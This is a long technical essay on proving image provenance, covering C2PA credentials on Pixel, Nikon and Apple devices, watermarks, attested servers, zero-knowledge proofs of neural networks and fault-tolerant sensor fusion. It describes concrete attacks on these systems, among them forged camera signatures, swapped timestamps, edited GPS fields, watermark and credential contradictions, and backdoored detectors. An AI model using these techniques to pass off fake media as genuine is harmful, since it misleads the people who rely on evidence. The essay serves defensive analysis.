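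Ordinary photographs from the phone get the value "computational capture", while pictures that the owner edits with the phone's AI tools get a value for generative editing. The camera app sets its description according to the capture mode. This matters on the Pro model because its longest zoom settings use a generative model that can change the shape of a letter in the photograph.

Anyone who copied a signing key could sign whatever they liked, so the phone creates each key inside a separate security chip, the Titan M2, which resists extraction. Google's servers issue a certificate only after receiving an attestation, which shows that the phone is genuine, that it started an approved version of Android, and how recently it received security updates. The attestation also shows that the request came from the registered camera app and that the key is inside the chip.

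This design earned the app Assurance Level 2, the highest rating C2PA currently defines. The rating concerns how well the device protects its keys and signing software, so a denoiser that invents details would not lower it.

The phone uses each key and certificate for only one photograph, because someone could otherwise match a photograph posted anonymously with one the same person posted under their real name. Google's servers don't ask for a user account and don't log internet addresses that could identify the user. A validator can establish that a genuine Pixel 10 took the picture, but the design deliberately prevents it from establishing which one. This is sensible for a phone but would be wrong for the storage hall, where the inspector needs to know that the frame came from the camera in the hall and not from an identical camera in an empty room next door.

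Timestamps normally require a connection to a server. The Pixel 10 instead keeps a second clock in a protected part of its processor, where the owner can't reset it. The phone synchronises this clock whenever it is online and can then sign its own timestamps offline, as long as it stays switched on.

Lynch and Hanna point out that all of this depends on the app and operating system being intact and up to date. In August 2026, Buchanan published an AI-generated picture with a valid credential identifying it as an unedited Pixel Camera photograph (*C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*). The highest assurance level therefore rates the design and does not guarantee every picture that a phone signs.

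### The Nikon Z6 III

Nikon added content credentials to its Z6 III camera in a firmware update on 27 August 2025. Within days, the photographer Adam Horshack discovered that he could make the camera sign image data that its sensor had not captured. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that he first obtained a valid credential for a picture from a camera that had no certificate. He later obtained one for an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane.

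The signature correctly identified the camera, and nobody had broken the cryptography. But users assumed that the camera's sensor had recorded any picture the camera signed, and a firmware flaw had let the camera sign one that its sensor had not recorded.

Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and suspended the service. The suspension stopped new certificates, but cameras that already had one could continue signing until they next connected to Nikon's cloud service. Nikon therefore also revoked the certificates, declaring them invalid before their expiry date. This affected honest users too, since Nikon told them they could no longer use the credentials on their existing photographs as proof of provenance.

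Revocation works only if validators check for it, and the available tools did not do so by default. When Horshack switched the check on, his picture of the pug correctly failed validation. He asked the developers of one widely used tool to make the check automatic. Nikon could not make that change itself, because other organisations maintain the tools. According to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026), the service was still switched off in August 2026.

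### What an independent security analysis found

The Nikon flaw affected one camera, whereas *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) examines weaknesses in the standard itself. The team came mostly from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and included a researcher from the US National Security Agency. They described the protocols mathematically and used formal analysis to work out what an attacker could achieve. They examined version 2.2 of the specification, several validators and version 0.1 of C2PA's product certification programme. Their April 2026 summary also covers versions 2.3 and 2.4 of the specification.

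C2PA promises that a validator will detect tampering with the credential and changes to the protected parts of the file. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that a trustworthy system must also protect the entire file, give the same result in every validator, and ensure that the camera and validator agree on the time. They conclude that C2PA achieves none of these five goals.

The camera's signature protects the picture, and the timestamp protects the signature, but nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp. An attacker can therefore replace the timestamp, and validators display the new date without a warning. If the hall's frames had no other signed date, an old picture of the empty hall could appear to come from a later night. The seismic stations that Sandia designed in the 1970s avoided this problem by putting the date and time inside the authenticated message. Golaszewski and colleagues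 similarly recommend including evidence of the time in the signed assertions.

C2PA makes revocation checks optional to protect privacy. A validator that queries a server about one certificate may reveal which picture somebody is looking at. The specification allows only these individual queries and forbids lists of revoked certificates, although the researchers argue that lists would protect privacy better. A validator could download the whole list and search it without revealing which certificate it was checking.

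The researchers tested Horshack's AI picture on two C2PA-certified validators. One reported a valid signature and the other an invalid one, and neither showed that Nikon had revoked the certificate. The researchers think the lack of mandatory checks is serious enough to defeat all five goals, since anyone with a compromised key can produce a new credential that passes.

Some parts of a file have no protection. The standard lets a camera leave certain regions out of the hash so that people can later delete private information, such as a photograph's location. The Pixel 10 Pro put its GPS coordinates in such a region. The researchers changed the coordinates, and a certified validator displayed the false location without detecting the change. They suggest that additional signatures could allow deletions while making other changes detectable.

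Credentials can also fail validation when nobody has changed the file. A picture from a pilot programme run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later, well short of the 22 months for which American law requires officials to keep election records. The specification relies on trusted timestamps to keep credentials valid after certificates expire, but timestamps are optional.

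C2PA's certification programme did little to prevent these problems. It relied largely on what companies reported about their own products, without testing them or examining their source code, and it set no security requirements for validators.

The Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the specification incorporate some of the team's suggestions. Version 2.3, dated December 2025, lets a program record which version of the specification it followed, but does not require it to. The researchers had identified missing version information as one cause of contradictory results. Version 2.3 also extended unprotected regions to another method of hashing files. According to Golaszewski and colleagues, version 2.4, released in April 2026, fixed none of the remaining problems.

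They advise against relying on C2PA yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. That advice applies most strongly to the public, who have to use whatever validator a website provides. An inspectorate could write its own validator, insist on revocation checks, reject files with unprotected regions and require a signed date in every frame. Those measures would remove much of the danger, but the standard itself doesn't require them.

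### Linking credentials to watermarks

Researchers at Microsoft, which helped found C2PA, are more hopeful about it. In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) recommend combining credentials with watermarks. An invisible watermark is information hidden in a picture through small changes to its pixels. It can survive compression or a screenshot that would remove the credential. The watermark need only contain an identification number, which software uses to fetch a copy of the credential from online storage.

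The fetched credential describes the picture as it was before anyone uploaded it. If a website has since compressed the file, the hash no longer matches, so the validator cannot use the hash to rule out small alterations. A person can still compare the two versions if the credential includes a thumbnail. Watermarking also changes the pixels. This hardly matters in a holiday photograph, but a laboratory measuring faint differences in brightness would need to check that the watermark didn't affect its results.

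Young and colleagues also considered fingerprints, short summaries that stay similar when a picture changes slightly. Software can compare a picture's fingerprint with a database of known pictures. The researchers found this useful for investigators who examine a case by hand, but not reliable enough for high-confidence results.

They reached a similar conclusion about credentials from conventional cameras that work offline. To make these trustworthy, manufacturers would need to build in secure enclaves, which are isolated areas of hardware that protect keys and signing code from the rest of the device. Since version 2.3, certificates can indicate how secure the signing device is, so a validator could display a weakly protected credential differently from a strong one. But an enclave doesn't solve the whole problem. The Z6 III signed the wrong picture, which can happen even when nobody has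 stolen a key.

Another danger is that people will misread an accurate credential. Young and colleagues describe "reversal" attacks, which make real media look synthetic or synthetic media look real. Suppose a bystander's photograph shows what a man was holding when the police shot him. Someone who wants to discredit the photograph uses an AI tool to alter a patch of sky and posts the new version. Its credential truthfully records an AI edit. If a website reduces that record to the label "AI", many readers will dismiss the entire picture, even though the edit changed only the sky.

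The researchers propose showing where in the picture each edit was made, with thumbnails of earlier versions where possible. They would show the public only high-confidence results and leave weaker evidence to forensic investigators. They are also wary of giving everyone access to watermark detectors, because an attacker could keep testing altered pictures until one produced the desired result.

### When the credential and the watermark disagree

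Combining the two methods helps only if someone compares their results. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026), in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, point out that validators check the credential without looking for a watermark, while watermark detectors ignore the credential. Putting the two results together gives four possibilities:

| | No AI watermark found | AI watermark found |
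|---|---|---|
| No valid credential | No evidence either way | Probably AI-generated, history unknown |
| Valid credential | Consistent with an ordinary photograph | Consistent if the credential declares AI, contradictory if it doesn't |

To make credentials and watermarks contradict each other, the researchers generated 500 pictures with an AI model and hid a 256-bit number in each as a watermark. They then attached credentials that described only an ordinary edit and contained no source type. Each picture passed the credential check as an edited image, while its watermark identified it as AI-generated. The researchers didn't need to forge a signature, because the signer had left out the fact that the picture was AI-generated.

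Nemecek and colleagues say that the standard permits this omission. C2PA's guidance requires a source type for newly created content, but the misleading credentials described an existing file that someone had opened for editing. A validator cannot use the signature to check whether the signer chose the right description.

The researchers then tested a program that compares both results. It correctly classified all 3,500 test images, including 1,500 that they had compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot. The program counted a watermark as present if at least 192 of its 256 bits were correct. If the bits read from an unmarked picture behave like coin tosses, about 128 will match by chance, with a standard deviation of √(256 × ½ × ½) = 8. The threshold is eight standard deviations above that average, so false matches should be extremely rare.

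The perfect score doesn't show that the program would withstand a determined attacker, because the test included routine changes to the pictures but no deliberate attempt to remove the watermark. Tools for removing watermarks exist, and a picture without its watermark would move to the bottom-left cell of the table, among the ordinary photographs. Other attacks copy an AI watermark onto a real photograph, which would create a false contradiction. The researchers also signed the credentials with certificates they had made themselves, which are not on C2PA's list. A real attacker would need an editing program with a recognised certificate. A contradiction is therefore a good reason to investigate a picture, but it doesn't settle which record is wrong.

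### Who uses credentials, and who must

Leica sold the first consumer camera with content credentials in October 2023. Canon (2026) began offering a complete system to news organisations in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in May 2026, for two camera models. Sony's service covers still photographs but not video. According to Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution*, the service can verify that the camera photographed a three-dimensional subject rather than a flat picture on a screen. No signature could expose the printed photograph in front of the hall camera's lens, but a similar check might.

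Phones will probably make credentials much more common. In May 2026, Google announced credentials for video on the Pixel 8, 9 and 10 (Jetstream Blog, *Google Pixel 8, 9, and 10 to Add C2PA Content Credentials*, 2026). Its messaging app began to display credentials in September. The app shows the history attached to a file but doesn't tell users whether the content is real or fake (Sood, *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos*, 2026). Also in September, Apple announced its own signing feature with the iPhone 18 Pro. Gregory, who had argued for such features for more than a decade, writes in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (2026) that it signs photo data at the moment of capture.

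TikTok joined the C2PA steering committee in July 2026. In October, the British government announced in Government Communications' *Content Credentials* that it would trial credentials on some of its own content. Makers of AI image generators have been less consistent. Nemecek and colleagues cite a survey in which 38 per cent of generators had adequate watermarking and 18 per cent used C2PA-style labels.

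New laws require more of them to act. *AI Content Must Now Carry a Label. Cameras Are Next* (Katz, 2026) summarises the main duties. Katz works for a company that develops provenance technology and so has a stake in such laws.

| Law | From | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | 2 August 2026 | AI providers mark synthetic output in a form that machines can read, and those who use AI to make deepfakes label them |
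| California AI Transparency Act | 2 August 2026 | Large AI providers embed a disclosure in their output and offer a free tool for reading it |
| California AI Transparency Act | 1 January 2027 | Large online platforms display provenance data and stop removing it |
| California AI Transparency Act | 1 January 2028 | Cameras, phones and voice recorders create provenance records by default |

Neither law requires C2PA by name, though Katz expects many companies to use it. Breaches of the EU duties can cost up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. California's penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a new violation. China also requires labels on AI-generated content but has no comparable duty for camera makers.

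These laws mainly help people distinguish synthetic media from recordings, which courts also need to do. An advisory committee on American federal evidence rules has drafted a procedure for disputes over deepfakes. The party alleging a fake would first have to produce enough evidence to support a finding that the item is fake. The other party would then have to show that the item is more likely than not authentic. Katz argues that a valid credential would be strong evidence at that stage, while a missing one would prove little unless there was reason to expect one.

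Medicine and satellite imaging have older ways of recording how an image was produced. Satellite agencies label their products by processing level, from the raw signal to corrected images. DICOM, the standard format for medical scans, allows digital signatures and has a field that distinguishes original images from those derived from other images. But a scan that a neural network reconstructs directly from MRI measurements would normally count as original, because the network didn't start from another image. A doctor therefore can't tell from that field whether the scanner measured a small detail or the network added it.

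## Can one prove that the right program processed the right raw data?

Software has to turn the data from a camera chip into a picture. On most colour chips, each pixel sits behind a red, green or blue filter and measures only that colour. The software estimates the other two from neighbouring pixels, a step called demosaicing, so two-thirds of the colour values in a finished photograph are estimates. It also corrects for uneven light from the lens, adjusts the brightness and compresses the file.

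A camera maker therefore must choose between signing raw data that nobody can view and signing a picture that software has already changed. If the camera signs late, an attacker may also feed false pixels into the connection between the chip and the processor, or take over the operating system and swap the picture just before the camera signs it.

The inspector needs evidence that the input was the frame the sensor signed, and that an agreed program turned that frame into the output. The program can run on hardware that signs a statement of which program it is running, but the inspector then has to trust the hardware's makers. Alternatively, whoever runs the program can attach a mathematical proof to the result, which removes most of the need for that trust but takes far more computing.

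### Signing inside the sensor

A post on Apple's Security Research blog (Apple, 2026) describes a hardware solution called Apple Reference Image, an optional mode for the main camera of the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max. The phone creates what Apple calls a secure digital negative, which Apple's servers later develop into a viewable picture.

When the owner turns the mode on, the sensor restarts in a state in which it signs the pixel data immediately after capture. Its own firmware cannot modify the data in this state, so even someone who controls the phone's operating system can't change a pixel without invalidating the signature. Gregory, whom Apple briefed before the launch, explains that each sensor generates its own key pair on the factory line and never releases the private key.

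The phone's Secure Enclave, a separate security processor, adds a second signature. Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, write the two signatures roughly like this:

σ₁ = Sign_sensor(R, h)

σ₂ = Sign_enclave(hash(σ₁), M)

R is the raw frame and h is a hash of the timestamp and device records. M is information from outside the sensor, such as the zoom setting and focal length. Because the second signature covers a hash of the first, nobody can take the zoom setting from one photograph and attach it to another. Apple signs a record that ties both keys to the same phone.

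The phone also requests a signed timestamp from Apple every 15 minutes on average and keeps the latest one. A photograph that includes this timestamp must have been taken after Apple issued it. After the capture, the phone requests another timestamp, which sets the latest time the photograph could have been taken. Both timestamps are part of the signed data, so an attacker can't replace them the way Golaszewski and colleagues replaced the timestamps of content credentials.

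But the interval can be long. TechSpot's *Apple details how the iPhone 18 Pro can cryptographically prove a photo* (2026) notes that an offline phone can add the later timestamp once it reconnects. If a camera like this in the storage hall were offline from 6 p.m. to 6 a.m., the two times on every frame would be about twelve hours apart. The timestamps would then prove that a frame came from that night, but not that it was taken at 3:10 a.m.

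### What the servers check

If the owner wants a viewable reference image, the phone uploads the whole negative to Private Cloud Compute, Apple's system of servers for private data. Before uploading, the phone requires an attestation from the server. The server's hardware computes a hash of the software it has started and signs the hash. The phone checks the signature and looks for the hash in a public log of approved releases. Apple can add entries to this log but cannot remove them.

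The server then checks the signatures from the sensor and the Secure Enclave, confirms that both came from the same phone, and develops the picture. Apple's signing service signs the resulting JPEG with a signature that combines RSA, an established method, with a method designed to withstand quantum computers. The sensor's signature has no such protection, so someone with a powerful enough quantum computer might one day forge new negatives. Pictures that Apple had already signed would keep the stronger protection.

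A newspaper reader who checks a reference image sees only the finished picture, the time limits and Apple's signature. The signature shows that Apple's service accepted this picture as the developed version of a frame that a genuine iPhone sensor signed between those two times. To believe this, the reader must trust the sensor and Secure Enclave, Apple's factory records and time service, the server hardware, the developing program, and the service that holds the final key. Nearly all of these belong to Apple. In June 2026 Apple also announced that Private Cloud Compute would run on Google's servers, with security hardware from Intel and Nvidia, so the reader must trust those companies too.

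Tsai (2026), in *Apple Reference Image*, quotes Apple as saying that experts can examine the software that develops a negative to verify that it doesn't alter the negative in the process. This is an advantage over a phone that signs a picture after processing it with its own unpublished software.

The design deliberately hides which phone took a picture. Schneier (2026), in *Apple's Verified Photography System*, writes that the system can show that several images came from the same iPhone, but Apple states that an outside observer cannot tell whether any two reference images came from one device. This anonymity protects a photographer in a war zone but, like the Pixel 10's, makes the picture less useful as evidence from the storage hall.

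The undeveloped negative would serve the inspector better. It contains the raw data, which the inspector would need to check the development. According to an Apple support page that a reader quotes under Schneier's post, it may also include the phone's serial number and the full frame, regardless of the zoom setting. But according to Gregory, the phone moves a negative to the deleted photos once the servers have developed it, and erases it after 30 days unless the owner recovers it.

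### Compromised sensors and photographed screens

Apple lists resistance to tampering among the system's core requirements. An attacker who interferes with the sensor or controls the phone's software should not be able to make a false reference image. If this protection fails, Apple can revoke a single photograph or everything from one sensor, even years later.

Apple decides what to revoke partly with a learned model. A thief who extracted a sensor's key could sign any data, and the data would pass every signature check. The servers therefore also score whether the raw data have the physical characteristics expected of an Apple sensor. If a sensor's pictures deviate too far from what it should produce, Apple can revoke them all. Gregory reports that an AI model does the scoring and that Apple keeps the model's workings private, which he finds defensible because publishing them would help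 attackers.

Outsiders cannot measure how often the model is wrong. The model doesn't change the picture, so its mistakes can't add or remove a figure, but a false alarm could discredit genuine photographs. A reader of Schneier's blog raised the related danger that someone might deliberately compromise a journalist's phone so that Apple would revoke the journalist's evidence.

The revocation service keeps a private record of which sensor took each photograph. Viewers check a picture against a list stored on their own device, which is the approach Golaszewski and colleagues preferred for content credentials.

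None of the signatures can reveal that a camera photographed a screen, just as none could reveal the printed photograph in front of the hall camera's lens. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that software developers raised this objection soon after Apple published the design. Gregory notes that Apple's paper doesn't specify whether the fraud model looks for screens, although specialist camera apps have done so for some time. The company Succinct makes a toolkit for such apps that records extra information about the circumstances of the capture to help people detect the trick.

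The development step may also use a learned model. Apple's servers have to demosaic the frame, and either a fixed formula or a processing model can do this. PetaPixel's *Apple’s RAW Processing is Finally Evolving After a Decade* (2026) describes a new version of Apple's general software for raw photographs, in which one learned model demosaics the frame and removes noise at the same time. That software is a separate product from Reference Image, but if the servers used a similar model, Apple's signature would also cover the model's guesses about fine detail. Experts who examine the server software should check whether it contains such a model.

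### The right program may still misbehave

An attestation identifies a program by its hash, but a hash doesn't describe what the program does. Husain and Nguyen take this argument from a 2004 paper by Haldar, Chandra and Franz. In that paper's example, a remote computer can prove that it is running the email program Outlook 5.1, but the recipient usually wants to know whether Outlook follows some security rule. For that, the recipient has to trust the company that wrote Outlook.

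In Husain and Nguyen's notation, m(B) is the hash of a program B, and L is the log of approved programs. The phone accepts B if

the attestation of m(B) is valid, and m(B) is in L.

Neither condition depends on what the program does, so if the log contains one program that develops photographs and another that also secretly keeps copies, the phone will accept either.

Husain and Nguyen built both programs to demonstrate this. They ran the experiment on local servers that imitated the attestation and the log, not on Apple's production system. They sent 27 photographs to each program. Every check succeeded, and the two programs returned byte-for-byte identical JPEG files. When the researchers removed the second program from the log, the test software rejected it, which showed that the checks were working.

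The second program used each photograph for one step of training a small neural network and saved about 48 kilobytes of the gradient. In the first layer of such a network, the gradient for a weight equals the pixel multiplied by the gradient for the neuron's bias (a constant that the neuron adds). Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient therefore gives the pixel. For example, if the weight gradient is 0.1 and the bias gradient is 0.5, the pixel is 0.2. The researchers recovered every photograph almost perfectly, though only at the reduced size of 64 by 64 pixels used for training. The secret work added at most about 2 milliseconds to the typical response time.

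The researchers say the experiment doesn't show that Apple keeps or learns from anyone's photographs. They also assume that whoever runs the log has approved the dishonest program. Outside experts might find such a program by examining Apple's published software, but Husain and Nguyen give some reasons why they might miss it. Apple may publish some programs up to 90 days late, experts can't reliably match the published source code to the programs that actually run, and a neural network's weights can contain behaviour that isn't visible in the code.

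The second program kept data but returned the correct picture. An inspector is more worried about an approved program that changes the picture, and the phone's two conditions would not stop that either. However, a changed picture is more likely to be caught, because someone who still has the raw image can process it again with other software and compare the results, while a secret copy on a server leaves no trace in the output.

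Husain and Nguyen recommend restricting what the program can do. It should have no permanent storage and no outgoing connections beyond those it needs, and independent reviewers should check these permissions. Reviewers can more easily confirm that a program has nowhere to save a photograph than that it contains no code to save one.

### Processing inside the camera

Uploading the negative is a drawback for a photographer who wants to keep something from the cloud provider, or for a storage hall whose owner won't let images leave the site. *Signing Right Away* (Jang, 2025) proposes a design that keeps all the processing in the device. The sensor and the processor authenticate each other, and their connection is encrypted and protected against altered or repeated frames. The processor develops the picture in a trusted execution environment, an isolated area that the main operating system can't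 read or change, and signs the finished file there as a content credential.

Both designs prevent an attacker from feeding false pixels into the cable, but they differ in what the relying party can check later. Apple's negative carries the sensor's signature on the raw data, so anyone who keeps it can develop the frame again. In *Signing Right Away*, the signature that leaves the device covers the finished picture. The relying party doesn't have to trust a cloud service, but must trust that the isolated area in that particular device is secure and that the developing program inside it is sound.

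Apple's developers moved the work off the phone because the person holding it may want to deceive and has unlimited time to attack it. A server in a guarded building is harder for an attacker to open. The choice is more difficult for the storage hall, because the host controls the building where the camera stands and might object just as strongly to a server that the foreign inspectorate controls.

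### Running the program again

If the inspector has the signed raw frame and a copy of the program, the most direct check is to run the program again on another computer, which removes the need to trust the first one. If the program does only whole-number arithmetic, the two outputs should match exactly, so comparing their hashes is enough.

Neural networks usually compute with rounded decimals, so the order of additions can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Many models use number formats with about this precision.

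A graphics chip splits a long sum among thousands of small processors and then combines their partial results. Different chips and software versions split the sum differently, so two computers that run the same program on the same data can produce results that differ in the last digits. The hashes of those results would then be completely different, even though nobody had cheated.

These small differences can change the result. If the cutoff is 0.5 and one computer gives a box a score of 0.50001 while another gives it 0.49999, only the first reports a person in the hall. A language model writes one word fragment at a time and uses each to choose the next, so one tiny difference can lead to a different sentence. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He and colleagues (2025) gave a model the same request 1,000 times with all deliberate randomness switched off and got 80 different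 answers. The answers differed mainly because the server processed requests in groups, and the size of the group changed the order of the additions. When they rewrote the software to keep the order fixed, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the model ran more slowly.

If an inspector allows small differences between the two runs, a dishonest host can exploit that allowance. For example, if each pixel of a denoised frame may differ by 0.01 from the second run, random rounding errors will hardly affect the 10,000-pixel detector described earlier, but a host who chooses the direction of every change can make the detector miss a person. The allowance therefore has to be small enough to be harmless even if a host deliberately uses all of it.

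A second run also requires someone to hand over the raw frame. The host may be willing to let the inspectorate know that nobody entered the hall, but not to let it see the containers.

### Proving an edit without showing the original

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation was done correctly without revealing its private inputs. The host could use one to prove something about the signed frame without handing over the frame.

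ZK-IMG applies this to edited photographs. Kang, Hashimoto and colleagues describe it in *ZK-IMG: Attested Images via Zero-Knowledge Proofs to Fight Disinformation* (2022). A camera takes a photograph x and signs its hash h. An editor applies a permitted edit f, such as a crop, and publishes the result y, together with h, the camera's signature and a proof of this statement:

there is an x such that hash(x) = h and f(x) = y.

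A reader checks the camera's signature on h and then the proof, without seeing x. If both are valid, the published picture is a crop of a picture the camera signed. With an ordinary content credential, the reader would have to trust the editing program's description of the crop. For a series of edits, each proof can reveal the hash of the intermediate picture without revealing the picture itself, and the next proof starts from that hash.

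To make such a proof, software turns the edit into equations between whole numbers. Suppose the edit converts a colour pixel to grey by taking 30 per cent of its red value, 59 per cent of its green and 11 per cent of its blue. The equation is

100g + r = 30R + 59G + 11B, with r between 0 and 99.

Here g is the grey value and r is the remainder from rounding down. For a pixel with red 200, green 100 and blue 50, the right side is 12,450, so g must be 124 and r 50. If the programmer forgot the limit on r, a forger could set g to 0 and r to 12,450, and the equation would still hold. The reader therefore has to trust that whoever wrote the equations described the edit correctly.

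A large photograph produces many millions of equations, too many for a reader to check in a reasonable time. Many proof systems therefore encode the values as polynomials. The prover commits to these polynomials, so that they can't change, and then shows that the equations hold at a randomly chosen point. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points. If there are p points to choose from, a false statement passes the test with a probability of at most d/p. For d = 10⁸ and p = 10⁷⁶, that is one in 10⁶⁸. The software calculates the point from a hash of the commitments, so the prover can't pick a convenient one. Extra random terms keep the original pixels secret.

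Much of the computation goes into proving that x has the hash h, because an ordinary hash function scrambles its input thoroughly and every step of the scrambling needs its own equations. In *VerITAS: Verifying Image Transformations at Scale* (2024), Datta, Chen and Boneh reduced this work with a hash that relies mostly on simple sums, which suits a camera with little computing power. The camera has to sign this hash instead of the usual kind. Proving an edit of a 30-megapixel photograph then took just over 13 minutes and cost about $0.54 in rented computing. With a more powerful computer as the signer, which could do more of the preparation itself, the proof took just over three minutes and cost $0.13. A reader could check either proof in under a second.

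The reader of such a proof no longer has to trust the editor, the editing software or the editor's computer. The reader still has to trust the camera, including its sensor, its key and the certificate that identifies it, and the list of permitted edits. If the list allows the host of the storage hall to crop a frame, the host can crop out the door, and the proof will still correctly show that the remaining picture is part of a signed frame.

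### How large a neural network can one prove?

A neural network is also a long calculation, so the same method can cover it. The supplier publishes a commitment to the model's weights, which works like a hash but can keep the weights secret. The host then proves that running the model with the committed weights on a frame with the signed hash gave this output. Additions and multiplications are easy to turn into equations. Steps such as replacing every negative number with zero are harder because they need extra equations to establish each number's sign.

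The equations use whole numbers, so an engineer first has to convert the model's decimal weights. The converted model can behave slightly differently from the original, so the inspectorate should test the converted version. Conversion also removes the differences between machines, because whole-number sums come out the same in any order.

Proving times depend heavily on the model. *zkCNN* (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2021) took 88 seconds to produce a proof for VGG-16, an image classifier with about 15 million weights. *zkPyTorch* (2025) cut this to 2.2 seconds. For language models, *zkGPT* (2025) proved a run of GPT-2, which has more than 100 million weights, in under 25 seconds. *zkLLM* (2024) needed just under 15 minutes for a model with 13 billion weights. Proving times have fallen so quickly that newer systems have probably improved on all of these figures.

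For the hall's camera, the size of the picture matters as much as the size of the model. The VGG-16 proofs used pictures of 32 by 32 pixels (1,024 in all), and a frame of two million pixels is about 1,950 times as large. If proof time grew in proportion, each frame would take about 72 minutes at the *zkPyTorch* speed, and a night's 720 frames would take 36 days. Several machines could share the work, but proving a denoiser that must process every pixel still takes a lot of computation.

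On these figures, proving a small classifier's output on a reduced picture is practical, even many times a night. The proof would have to include the reduction step, since otherwise the host could substitute another picture. It is also practical to spend minutes or hours on a proof for a single frame that the two sides dispute, but not to prove every frame of a high-resolution video through a large model. Husain and Nguyen mention zero-knowledge proofs as a possible alternative for Reference Image, but note that proofs for neural and image-processing software still take a lot of computation.

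Attested hardware doesn't have this problem, because the model runs at nearly its normal speed. The inspector has to accept more trust in return:

| Method | What the inspector learns | Whom or what the inspector must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Attested hardware | An approved program was running on genuine hardware when the output appeared | The sensor, the makers of the hardware, and whoever approves the programs |
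| Second run | The program gives this output, or something very close to it, for this frame | The sensor and the inspector's own computer |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed model gives exactly this output for some frame with the signed hash | The sensor, the proof software and the mathematics behind it |

The host also has to consider who sees the frame. A second run shows it to the inspector, while attested hardware passes it to the program on the server. A zero-knowledge proof hides the frame from the inspector, but the computer that makes the proof needs the whole frame. If the host lacks the computing power and rents a server, that exposes the frame to the server's owner unless the server is attested.

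### A correct proof of a flawed model

Suppose the sensor signs the raw frame, the supplier commits to the denoiser and detector, and the host proves that these models found nobody in the frame. A person could still be there, because the detector may have a backdoor or the denoiser may have smoothed the figure into the wall. The proof would still be valid, because it shows only that the committed models produce this result from this frame.

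The proof makes earlier tests more useful because it shows that the host is running the same detector the inspectorate tested, which the inspectorate couldn't otherwise be sure of. If the inspectorate measured the detector's error rate on 10,000 frames, that rate applies to tonight's report, as long as the hall looks like the test pictures and nobody has chosen the input to fool the model. If researchers discover a fault in the model next year, the inspectorate can also identify every report the model produced.

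A supplier may want to publish only a commitment to the weights, to stop competitors from copying the model. The inspector can then confirm that the weights haven't changed, but can't examine them for signs of a backdoor or use them to try to work out its trigger. An inspectorate that wants to check for both changes and backdoors has to insist on seeing the weights before it accepts the commitment.

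## Can other sensors or a second model expose the error?

A correct proof cannot show that the camera filmed a printed photograph or that the detector has a blind spot. The inspector needs other evidence that isn't affected by the same fault.

Nuclear material gives off heat, so suppose the storage hall also has three thermometers beside one container, which read 24.1, 24.3 and 19.0 °C. A simple way to combine the readings is to take the median, or middle value, which is 24.1. If only the third thermometer is faulty, the median will still be one of the other two readings, even if the third reads −40 or 500. But if the host tampers with two thermometers so that both read 19.0, the median becomes 19.0, and the accurate thermometer appears to be the faulty one.

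### Outvoting a false sensor

Every thermometer has a margin of error, so its reading is an interval. *Doubly Optimal Secure Multicasting* (2011) describes a method from the computer scientist Keith Marzullo for combining n such intervals when up to f of the sensors may be faulty. The method takes the smallest interval that contains every place where n − f of the intervals overlap. If three thermometers give 23 to 25, 24 to 26 and 18 to 20 degrees, and one may be faulty, the result is 24 to 25 degrees, the only range where two of the intervals overlap.

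The result always contains the true temperature, because all the honest intervals contain it and there are at least n − f of them. The result is useful only if it is also narrow. Each end of the result lies inside at least n − f intervals, and at most f of those are false, so at least n − 2f are honest. If fewer than half the sensors are false, n − 2f is at least one, so some honest interval contains both that end and the true temperature. The distance between them can't exceed the width of that interval. If half the sensors are false, they can make the result arbitrarily wide.

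If fewer than a third of the intervals are false, at least one correct interval must contain both ends of the combined interval, so the combined interval is no wider than that correct one. *Optimal Fault-Tolerant Data Fusion in Sensor Networks* (2022) found that Marzullo's method performed well in simulations with ten sensors, up to three of them faulty. *A Secure Sensor Fusion Framework for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2021) uses the same counting argument for cars. If an attacker controls q of N sensors and N − 2q is at least 1, every group of N − q sensors includes at least one that the attacker doesn't control.

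Sensors can also check one another when they measure different things. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, study a system that changes over time according to

x(t+1) = Ax(t)

y(t) = Cx(t) + e(t).

Here x is the system's state, such as the position and speed of a trolley, and A describes how the state changes from one step to the next. C describes what the p sensors measure, y is the list of readings, and e is what the attacker adds to them. The entries of e are zero for sensors the attacker hasn't tampered with and can be any number for the others.

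Suppose two possible starting states differ in a way that only 2q sensors would ever register. An attacker who controls q of them can make those q report the other state. Half of the 2q sensors then match one state and half match the other, and nobody can tell which half is false. Recovering the state despite q false sensors therefore requires every possible difference to show up in more than 2q sensors at some point. Fawzi and colleagues prove that this condition is also sufficient. It means that q must be less than half the total number of sensors, and they show that almost all systems can tolerate any q below that limit.

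Some systems can be fooled by an attacker who controls fewer than half of their sensors. If three sensors measure a trolley's position and two measure its speed, all five eventually register a difference in speed, because speed changes position. But only the three position sensors register a difference in where the trolley started, so an attacker who controls two of them can give the system a false position.

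The result assumes that the engineer knows A and C exactly, that there is no ordinary noise, and that the attacker controls the same sensors throughout. Finding the state that requires the fewest false sensors can take too long in a large system, so Fawzi and colleagues propose a faster method that works under stricter conditions.

None of this makes it likely that the attacker controls fewer than half of the sensors. If one contractor installed all five with the same software, an attacker who can break into one can probably break into all of them.

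### How much a second model adds

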